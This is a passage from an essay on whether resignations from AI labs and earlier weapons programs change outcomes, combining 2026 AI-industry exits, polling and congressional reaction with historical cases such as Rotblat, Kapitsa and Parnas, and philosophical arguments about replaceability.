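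Planned publicity makes the warning's reach less informative, but it doesn't make the warning false, and no advocacy group controlled what Hubinger and Marks wrote. Advocacy groups' involvement would matter more if they had persuaded Coxon to resign. If campaigners can persuade people to leave safe programs as well as unsafe ones, the resignation rates of the two move closer together, and each resignation becomes weaker evidence that the program is unsafe.

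### Three exits that drew less attention

Coxon resigned over the race to build superintelligence, not over military work, and the Pentagon had already excluded the company he left. Three other people left the Pentagon's suppliers over those companies' Pentagon contracts. Their departures are more relevant to a national AI program, although far fewer people noticed them.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026, soon after the company agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. She thought OpenAI had rushed the announcement before settling the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. René Mayrhofer, the Android security director, left Google over its classified contract.

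Sofia Liguori's objections went beyond that contract. She began to question her role at DeepMind when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military, according to Biddle. In an October resignation letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed AI would benefit society on balance. She had once hoped it would help decarbonize power grids and protect ecosystems.

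All three made more specific objections than Coxon did, and outsiders could check them against reported contract terms. Specific evidence evidently does not guarantee a large audience. Coxon's claim affected every reader personally, whereas a contract clause needs explaining.

The resignations also differed in timing. Kalinowski left about a week after OpenAI announced its deal, while it was still in the news, though Sam Altman had already promised to change parts of it. Liguori stopped working the day after Google's deal became public but did not resign until six months later, when the contract was no longer in the news. An earlier public exit might have had more influence on colleagues deciding whether to stay.

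Coxon's sacrifice was unusually easy to explain because he left two months before he would have received any shares. Axios noted that people who resigned earlier, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received theirs. But Axios first reported the lost shares when Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views, so they can't account for its initial spread. His access to the press probably helped more. He had arranged coverage in a national newspaper before he posted, while Liguori wrote to her colleagues and then gave interviews to The Intercept, a much smaller outlet.

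The companies also reacted differently. Senior people at Anthropic confirmed that they shared Coxon's fears, and journalists covered this as a separate story. Google defended its contract, so journalists had only a familiar dispute between a company and its critics to report.

Liguori had worked on routing electricity and Mayrhofer on phone security, so the public had little reason to think they knew of hidden dangers in classified projects. Their resignations showed that thoughtful employees found the known terms unacceptable. That can influence colleagues who are unsure which terms to accept, but it gives lawmakers few new facts. Alex Turner's exit was more informative because he published a detailed account of his negotiations with management.

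### What leavers may say

The law often prevents the best-informed people from sharing their evidence. Holders of a US security clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them after they leave, and revealing national defense information without permission can be a crime under the Espionage Act. Some agencies also require former staff to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer surrender the profits of a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

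Someone who leaves a classified AI project can usually say that they resigned and give a general reason, but they may be unable to describe the test result that alarmed them. Observers then can't tell whether the person who resigned had strong evidence or none.

Federal law gives employees of defense contractors some protection if they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. To be protected, they must report it to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials rather than a newspaper. The law is also poorly suited to complaints about "any lawful use" terms, because an employee who thinks a lawful use of AI is wrong may have no violation to report.

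People who work on ordinary commercial models face fewer restrictions, but they still can't publish trade secrets, which may include the results of internal experiments. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private company can often dismiss someone for criticizing it unless a statute forbids this.

Companies can also pay for silence, as OpenAI did until May 2024 with its non-disparagement agreements. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left, risking shares that he said made up most of his family's wealth. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned partly to "speak more freely" about the industry. Someone who signs such an agreement may be just as worried, but outsiders would see only an amicable departure.

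Retaliation can be informal and hard to prove. Former colleagues may refuse to give a reference, and rival companies may avoid hiring a known critic. A specialist in classified work also depends on keeping a clearance, and a foreign employee may depend on a visa.

Secrecy and fear make silence less reassuring. Suppose 50 people work on an open project, and each has a 2 percent chance of resigning publicly if the project is unsafe and a 0.5 percent chance if it is safe. If nobody resigns, an observer who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the project was unsafe should lower that estimate to 10 percent. If the project is classified, and secrecy and fear cut each person's chance of resigning publicly to a tenth of those rates, the same silence should lower the estimate only to 19 percent.

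### Public opinion before and after September

Polls show widespread concern about AI, but they do not measure how much of it Coxon caused. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. When YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, the combined share had fallen from 46 to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs.

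YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Some of the change may have come after Coxon's posts, but a three-year comparison cannot isolate the change in one week, particularly when the overall figure had already moved by ten points between two earlier polls.

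In a poll for The Economist taken between 18 and 21 September, ten days after the resignation, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These results can't extend the earlier series, because a question about serious risks is much broader than one about extinction.

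Other pollsters' questions differ too. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A person can be concerned about an outcome that they think unlikely, so the two figures don't show that alarm nearly tripled over the summer.

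To measure the effect of the resignation, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Even then, any change would also include the effects of other events that week.

Jain's poll also shows that voters can worry about AI without making it a political priority. Only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. A resignation that leads people to treat AI as a more important issue could therefore have more effect than one that only persuades them it is dangerous.

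### From attention to legislation

Congress reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already been working on one. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Some House Democrats asked to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

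By 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce one that would require a kill switch for AI. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the proposals. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and the midterm elections were less than two months away.

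Some early reports overstated progress toward a bipartisan AI safety bill. On 12 September, The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators block catastrophically dangerous models. But on 29 September, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

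By December, Congress had a new bipartisan caucus on AI, but bills on topics from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. Members were already discussing what the next Congress would do in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Nearly three months after the resignation, Coxon had helped put AI on the agenda but had not changed federal law.

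Laws often take years, so it is too early to call this a failure. People who resign can also keep speaking publicly long after their resignation has stopped being news. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, more than two years after he left OpenAI. Coxon was due to appear at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October at the speaker's request, as the city considered its own package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

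More attention might not produce the policy a leaver wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to the temporary ban Coxon suggested. A general AI safety law also might not restrict the Pentagon, so someone who resigns over military uses could win public sympathy and see no change to the contracts.

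Even a small effect on legislation could matter more than the work a person withholds by leaving. If a law would prevent 1,000 units of harm and a resignation raises its chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected benefit is 10 units. In the earlier example of someone leaving a harmful project, three months of lost work prevented 6 units. But very few resignations attract enough attention to change a law's chances that much, and most leavers should assume their own effect is close to zero.

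Replaceability also applies to the person who gives the warning. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. If that is right, another researcher's resignation might have drawn a similar reaction. If that resignation would have come three months later, Coxon's counterfactual impact was not the whole reaction but three extra months of attention, plus the effect of his making the case better or worse than the next person would have.

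## Scientists who left or refused earlier national weapons programs

It is too early to judge the full effects of the 2026 resignations, but the outcomes of older nuclear and missile programs are known. Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, and Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet bomb project in 1945. In 1957 eighteen West German physicists refused to work on nuclear weapons. In 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and thousands of academics pledged to refuse SDI money. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States forced out in 1955, later led China's missile program.

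| Case | Ease of replacement | Public? | Collective? | The program afterwards | The people afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Easy by then | No | No | Tested a bomb within seven months | Medical physics and disarmament |
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Easy on the bomb | No | No | Tested a bomb in 1949 | Lost his institute until 1955 |
| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | Hard as a group | Yes | Yes | No German bomb, but American ones for German forces | Civilian research |
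| Parnas, 1985 | Easy on the panel | Yes | No | The panel finished without him | Campaigned against SDI |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Easy for most grants | Yes | Yes | Spending rose, but nobody built the shield | Mostly other research |
| Qian, 1955 | Easy in America, hard in China | Yes | No | Both countries built long-range missiles | Led China's missile program |

### Rotblat's silent exit

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool under James Chadwick, raised the possibility of a bomb with him in November 1939. Their experiments contributed to a British report that helped persuade the United States to pursue an atomic bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. He joined Los Alamos in early 1944, believing that the only purpose of an Allied bomb was to deter Hitler from using one.

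*Rotblat Account*, taken from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, describes a dinner he had in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Groves said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and he asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted them. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

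Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested its first weapon less than seven months later. *The Early Days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, points out that even Germany's defeat did not slow the work. Rotblat was probably much harder to replace in 1940, when few physicists were studying whether a bomb was possible, than in 1944, when hundreds were building one.

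The order to keep quiet also prevented Rotblat from influencing colleagues. Many of them had joined mainly out of fear of a German bomb, so they had the same reason to leave as he did. He learned why they stayed from conversations before and long after he left. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists there had no moral scruples about the work. An open resignation might have encouraged those who feared for their careers, but it would have done little to address the other reasons for staying, so probably few would have followed him.

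Some who stayed hoped to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition never reached Truman, so staying had no more effect on that decision than leaving. After the war, though, scientists who had stayed helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

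Rotblat's later work mattered far more than his absence from Los Alamos. He moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide how others applied his research. He also organized a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize (Holdren, 2005, *Retrospective*). But Rotblat did not need to leave early to do any of this. Other veterans of the bomb project also came to Pugwash, and he could have gone home in August 1945 and started the same campaign. His early exit gave him unusual moral authority, but only once he could explain why he had left.

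### Kapitsa's bid for control

After Stalin died, American newspapers reported that Kapitsa, a leading Soviet low-temperature physicist, had spent years under house arrest for refusing to work on nuclear weapons. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated the story. In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, Kozhevnikov (1991) reconstructed what happened from Kapitsa's letters and concluded that he probably wanted more control over the bomb project, not a way out of it.

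In August 1945 Stalin's government put the Soviet atomic bomb project under Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was one of only two scientists on its nine-member governing committee. In October he complained to Stalin that Beria was rude to scientists, and asked to resign. In November he wrote that Beria held the conductor's baton but did not understand the score. He wanted the project to follow a single plan and administrators' orders to require a scientist's signature. Since his colleagues disagreed and he had no power to do things his way, he asked again to leave. Stalin released him in December.

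The same method had worked for Kapitsa before. In April 1943 he had complained to Stalin and his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov that industry was too slow to produce his new machines for making liquid oxygen. Within a month he was running a new government department for oxygen. He understood those machines better than anyone, but the bomb project could do without him much more easily because it already had a scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov. Giving Kapitsa what he wanted would also have weakened Beria, which made it a far bigger concession than the oxygen department.

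The project's leaders had also protected it against the loss of any one scientist by pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once and often giving similar tasks to two separate groups. Kapitsa considered this wasteful, but a program with duplicate teams can lose one and continue. On 25 January 1946, only a month or so after Kapitsa left, Kurchatov met Stalin, Beria and Molotov to discuss the work, according to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946).

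The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies had supplied an American design, and Beria could draw on prison labor and much of Soviet industry. These advantages could have concealed even a substantial loss from Kapitsa's departure. He might also have slowed the project by staying, if he had kept fighting with its leaders.

The quarrel led to Kapitsa's dismissal the following year from both the oxygen department and the physics institute he had founded. A government commission that included three of his scientific opponents had concluded that German machines, one of them seized after the war, made oxygen more economically than his. He protested that the commission was prejudiced, and his method later came into wide use in the Soviet Union and abroad, but an apparent substitute had been enough to end his bargaining power. He worked at his country house until Beria's fall in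 1953 and regained the institute in 1955.

Kozhevnikov contrasts Kapitsa with Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who kept his post by carrying out the government's campaigns against scientists while trying to soften them. Vavilov presented the report that led the academy to dismiss Kapitsa, then privately asked another institute to hire him. Kozhevnikov suggests that a more principled person in Vavilov's place might have been more dangerous to Soviet science. This is the strongest case for the worse-successor argument, since Stalin could easily have found a harsher president. But Vavilov lent his reputation to the persecution, and when colleagues pressed him in 1949 for a more aggressive speech about physicists, he eventually gave in.

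### The Göttingen Eighteen

In 1956 West Germans began to debate whether their new army should have tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, fission co-discoverer Otto Hahn and other physicists first tried to dissuade the government in private, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly described such weapons as little more than a further development of artillery.

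In the *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957*, Bopp, Born and 16 other physicists stated that each tactical atomic bomb or shell would have an effect similar to that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. They said that none of them would help to produce, test or use atomic weapons "in any way", but promised to go on supporting the peaceful use of atomic energy.

The signatories would have been hard to replace as a group, because they included Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, and a German bomb program would have needed people they had trained. But they sacrificed little by refusing, since West Germany had no bomb project for them to leave and they kept their university posts. Their motives also varied, according to a dissertation by Lorenz, which treats the declaration partly as public relations by nuclear physicists.

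West Germany never built a bomb, but the government's relations with its allies explain this better than the declaration does:

- In 1954, three years before the declaration, Adenauer had promised West Germany's allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. The weapons that the physicists objected to in 1957 were American.
- Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in the election that September, so the protest did not cost him power.
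- In November 1957 his defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, signed a secret agreement with France and Italy to cooperate on weapons research, including nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power in France in 1958.
- In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to give the army modern weapons, including ones that could carry nuclear warheads. The United States kept custody of the warheads.

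The physicists therefore failed in their immediate aim of keeping nuclear weapons away from the army. They probably made a national bomb somewhat less likely, since any chancellor wanting to break the 1954 promise would have known that many of the country's best physicists had refused in advance. But no chancellor ever tried, so nobody can tell how much their refusal would have mattered.

### Parnas and the boycott of SDI

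Parnas, a computer scientist, was not opposed to weapons in general. He had worked for years on software for Navy aircraft. In 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a nine-member panel, at $1,000 a day, on the computing needed to control the missile shield. He resigned on 28 June, as Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported two weeks later. In eight essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever trust the shield's software:

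1. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day of the attack.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
3. An attack might be over in half an hour, which would leave no time to find and fix errors.

The SDI office answered that SDI was a research program and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. The panel carried on. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) lists eight specialists apart from support staff, so it seems nobody replaced Parnas. The group concluded that adequate software was feasible within several years, but called battle control the "paramount" problem for the whole project. It recommended a less tightly coordinated system, so that engineers could judge its overall performance by testing small parts.

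This advice partly met Parnas's objections, and the panel thanked him, among others, for his help. But it also noted that an official study almost two years earlier had warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards. Parnas's resignation may have sharpened the panel's advice, but the panel could have reached it without him.

Parnas's resignation had more effect outside the panel than within it. *Science* wrote that the resignation had brought a dispute among computer scientists to light, according to *Statement on SDI* (1985). By September his letter and essays were in White House files (Reagan Library, *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*, 1985). That autumn he debated two members of the panel at MIT, and in December he testified to a congressional committee (Gordon, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, 1985). *"Star Wars" Revisited*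 (Bowyer, 2002) argues that the panel members at MIT explained how to build the software but never answered Parnas's point that nobody could test it.

The public was harder to persuade. In January 1985, five months before he resigned, 62 percent of Americans polled said a missile shield could work, and 23 percent said it could not. In November the figures were 58 and 27 percent, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The four-point shift could be partly sampling error, and other scientists, who had been attacking SDI all year, may also have contributed to it.

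Meanwhile, academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois had started a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. They included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The organizer Kogut reported in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that nearly 7,000 people eventually signed, including 21 Nobel laureates.

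The boycott did not leave SDI short of applicants. SDI's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the division working with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 percent. Money would have gone unspent only if the boycott had deterred another nine in ten applicants. It may still have lowered the quality of the research if the best physicists stayed away. SDI's chief scientist denied that the boycott had any impact and claimed that the vast majority of signatories worked in irrelevant fields.

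The pledge was also easiest to sign for the people SDI needed least. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over who funded their work, so signing might have meant promising to resign. SDI opponents there circulated a letter to Congress instead. Many physicists who disliked the shield were also willing to do the research. In a survey of 549 physicists, 62 percent opposed deploying the shield and 23 percent were in favor, but 77 percent supported basic laboratory research on it. In an interview for *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was unrealistic had repeatedly told him it was "good for my laboratory".

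But the organizers wanted to do more than cause a shortage of researchers. The pledge, reprinted in full in Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018), warned that scientists who took the money would lend the program legitimacy and help it win support in Congress. The signatories hoped to persuade Congress and the public to reject the program. The APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have refused the money silently if that had been their only aim.

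Congress funded SDI but gave Reagan less than he asked for. Months before most people signed the pledge, Mohr reported that Congress had cut $400 million from the request in 1984 and was likely to cut at least $700 million in 1985. Annual spending still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. The protest may have helped slow this growth, but Congress was also trying to reduce a large budget deficit.

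The United States never built the space-based shield. The technology proved much harder than Reagan had hoped, the cost was enormous, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Parnas was right to doubt that the shield would work, but that does not mean he stopped it. Bowyer notes that some of SDI's supporters credit the program with hastening the Soviet collapse. They would count any delay caused by the protest as a loss.

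Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, but he did not. He later decided he wanted no more contracts from the US military, and he was president of Science for Peace, a Canadian group, from 1990 to 1993.

### Qian's move to a rival program

Qian was born in China and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, during the Red Scare, American officials revoked his security clearance on suspicion that he had belonged to the Communist Party. They kept him under surveillance for five years and refused to let him leave the country. According to *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, from GALCIT, the Caltech laboratory where he taught, officials agreed in August 1955 to release him in exchange for American pilots whom China had captured in the Korean War. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep him, called it "the stupidest thing this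 country ever did".

Qian's case shows that a person can be much harder to replace in one country than in another. The United States had many other rocket engineers and put its first intercontinental missile into service in 1959. It had already excluded Qian from classified work for five years, so it lost little more when he left. China had almost nobody with comparable experience. Qian proposed a missile plan there in February 1956 and soon led the program. He did not leave the United States in protest, so his case offers little evidence about acts of conscience.

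If his move delayed American missiles by a week and brought Chinese ones forward by a year, looking only at the American program would miss nearly all of the move's effect. Most of that effect falls under *A*, the value of what people do elsewhere, and is positive or negative depending on whether one wanted China to have missiles.

Qian deserves only part of the credit for China's progress, which Erickson (2016) attributes to American and Soviet knowledge, combined with national resources that a centralized leadership could focus on missiles. Soviet aid to China's weapons programs expanded in 1957 after Mao Zedong backed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in a power struggle, according to a summary by the Wilson Center. That September Qian talked with Soviet officials about help with guidance systems, as the minutes in the Wilson Center's *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry* (1957)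 show. The first missile China produced, launched in November 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2. Without Soviet help Qian would have needed much longer. But the Soviet advisers had left a few months before the launch, and China then needed people who could design missiles without them.

American officials later exaggerated what Qian had taken with him. A 1998 intelligence briefing said that he had worked on the Titan missile and that his move gave China the missile's technology. But the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after Qian had left the United States (Aftergood 2008). He contributed skill and experience in organizing research, which the United States could not have protected by locking up documents. A government that drives away foreign AI researchers to protect secrets risks strengthening a rival in the same way.

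### Why famous cases mislead

These are mostly stories about famous people, and historians are more likely to remember an exit that seemed to matter. Suppose 1,000 people leave weapons programs and only 10 of those exits change anything. If historians remember half of the exits that mattered and 1 percent of the rest, they will remember about 5 that mattered and 10 that did not. A reader would then think a third of exits make a difference, when only 1 percent do.

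Later retellings also make individual scientists look more important. Kapitsa's struggle for control is remembered as a refusal on principle, and Qian is said to have had secrets that did not yet exist when he left.

Some biases work in the opposite direction. The Department of Energy calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons, but the official reason he gave for leaving was his wife. Anyone else who left with a cover story and never wrote about the real reason would be missing from the count. Historians also hear less about people who never joined, such as the physicist Lise Meitner, who declined to work on the bomb. If enough scientists quietly refuse at the start, a government may never begin a program for historians to study.

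### When leaving mattered

None of these departures or refusals visibly slowed the program involved. The two wartime and postwar bomb projects had enormous resources and governments determined to finish them. SDI had ten proposals for every grant it could fund. The Göttingen physicists' refusal might have caused a real shortage if West Germany had tried to build a bomb.

Qian and Rotblat both had a larger effect through their later work than by leaving a vacancy. Qian went somewhere that badly needed his skills. Rotblat spent decades on disarmament, and his early exit was only a small part of that.

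Publicity helped when a scientist could explain a specific objection before the decision was final. Parnas could publish his argument because it did not depend on secrets, and Congress voted on SDI's budget every year. The Göttingen physicists spoke before parliament voted on the army's weapons. Rotblat had to hide his reasons, and Kapitsa wrote only to Stalin, who had already chosen Beria.

Even under these conditions, the protesters came closest to getting what they wanted when other pressures favored the same outcome. West Germany's allies did not want it to have its own bomb, and the missile shield faced technical problems and a Congress worried about spending. The protests may have added to these pressures, but nothing in the record suggests they could have succeeded without them.

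## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Even if a national program would do the same thing whoever held a particular post, as the no-difference argument claims, taking the post could still be wrong. Philosophers have debated this since the 1970s, often using weapons research as an example. Even those who judge acts only by their results mostly reject replaceability as a general excuse, though some accept it in particular cases.

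### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of poor health. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research harder. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

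George therefore faces the worse-successor argument in a very pure form. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If he accepts, his family is better off and the weapons advance more slowly, so a utilitarian would say that he should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and objects to the reasoning behind it:

1. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses, he is responsible for the rival's extra progress.
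2. What George ought to do then depends on the plans of a man whose aims he rejects.
3. George's opposition to the weapons enters the calculation as one person's preference, and other people's interests outweigh it.
4. But George may have built his life around that opposition. Telling him to drop it whenever other people's plans tip the balance separates him from his own convictions, and so attacks his integrity.

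A utilitarian could try to avoid this conclusion by counting George's misery in the job as a cost. Williams replies that if taking the job is best, his misery is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing. A utilitarian could also accuse George of squeamishness. But the accusation treats his reluctance as an unpleasant sensation, when George regards it as a judgment that the work is wrong.

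Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his second case, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim kills the other one himself, and Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it. Jim would certainly save 19 people who are standing in front of him and begging him to accept, whereas George might slightly delay weapons that may never be used. An engineer who declines military work on principle is usually in a position like George's, but one who would be abandoning the only effort to fix a flaw that is about to kill people is much closer to Jim.

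Philosophers still interpret Williams's objection in many different ways, as Venkatesh notes in a doctoral thesis that defends utilitarianism against it. The objection also applies only to people who already have a strong conviction. An engineer who is mildly uneasy about a contract can't claim that staying would destroy their integrity.

### The bandits and the beans

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover separates two excuses that people often confuse. One is that somebody else will do it anyway, as a scientist might say about working on chemical weapons. The other is that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

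Glover answers the excuse about small contributions with a story. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They later have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but none would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. Glover rejects this claim with his principle of divisibility. If 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit therefore did a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people, which is as much harm as stealing one lunch.

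This does not answer the excuse about replacement. If one bandit stays home and another man takes his place, the bowls still end up empty. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, points out that the question has to include all the relevant facts, so it becomes "What if everyone accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" Again, nothing would change.

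Glover thinks looking at side effects is more promising. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, and a refusal on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues. These effects belong to *A* and *S* in the calculation of what leaving achieves. He adds that someone who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible would have to deceive people constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of their life. They might also come to despise themselves, which makes it harder to act well in general.

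Side effects do not always favor refusing. Glover imagines a scientist considering a weapons job who has no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work. He concedes that the side effects might then favor taking the job. So for someone who judges acts only by their consequences, "someone else will do it" is occasionally a good excuse.

### When an act matters only together with others

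In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act on its own makes nobody worse off.

The same thing can happen when five managers at an AI company vote on whether to release a surveillance tool that will do 100 units of harm. Release requires three votes, and all five vote yes.

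| Managers who refuse | Votes for release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Released |
| 1 | 4 | Released |
| 2 | 3 | Released |
| 3 | 2 | Blocked |

Each of the five managers can truthfully say, "If I had refused, the company would have released it anyway." But together they caused the harm, and any three of them could have prevented it by refusing.

Parfit rejected equal shares, such as a fifth of the blame (20 units) for each manager, as a guide to action. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) repeats one of his reasons. Suppose five people rescue 25 others, but four rescuers would have been enough. If the fifth claims credit for five lives, joining the rescue looks better than going elsewhere to save one person who would otherwise die, even though joining saves no additional lives. A safety researcher on an overstaffed team could make the same mistake by claiming a share of everything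 the team achieves.

Parfit's principle fits replacement less well than it fits voting. If 50 candidates are waiting for an engineer's job, the work stops only if the engineer and all 50 refuse. But the candidates have not done anything yet, so they and the engineer are not a group causing harm together. A simpler response to the replaceability excuse is that the engineer is the one doing the work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting someone just before a hitman would have. This is still wrong under most moral theories other than consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results.

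### Small chances of a large effect

Kagan tries to explain what is wrong with such acts using only their expected results. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order of 25. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed.

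The managers can reason the same way if they vote in secret. A manager's approval makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four approve. If each of the others has an independent 50 percent chance of approving, that probability is 6/16, or 37.5 percent, so approving does 37.5 units of expected harm. If each has a 90 percent chance, the probability falls to 4.9 percent and the expected harm to 4.9 units. An expected harm of 4.9 units is still a strong reason to refuse unless approving also does a lot of good.

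If a manager is certain that the other four will approve, the expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts this implication and gives the example of a shopper who learns from reliable informants that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The shopper's purchase would be the 67th and could not affect the order, so a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from any influence on other people. An engineer who knew that an identical successor would start the next morning would be in the same position, but real engineers rarely know this. If there is a 5 percent chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and filling it leads to 200 units of harm, taking it does 10 units of expected harm.

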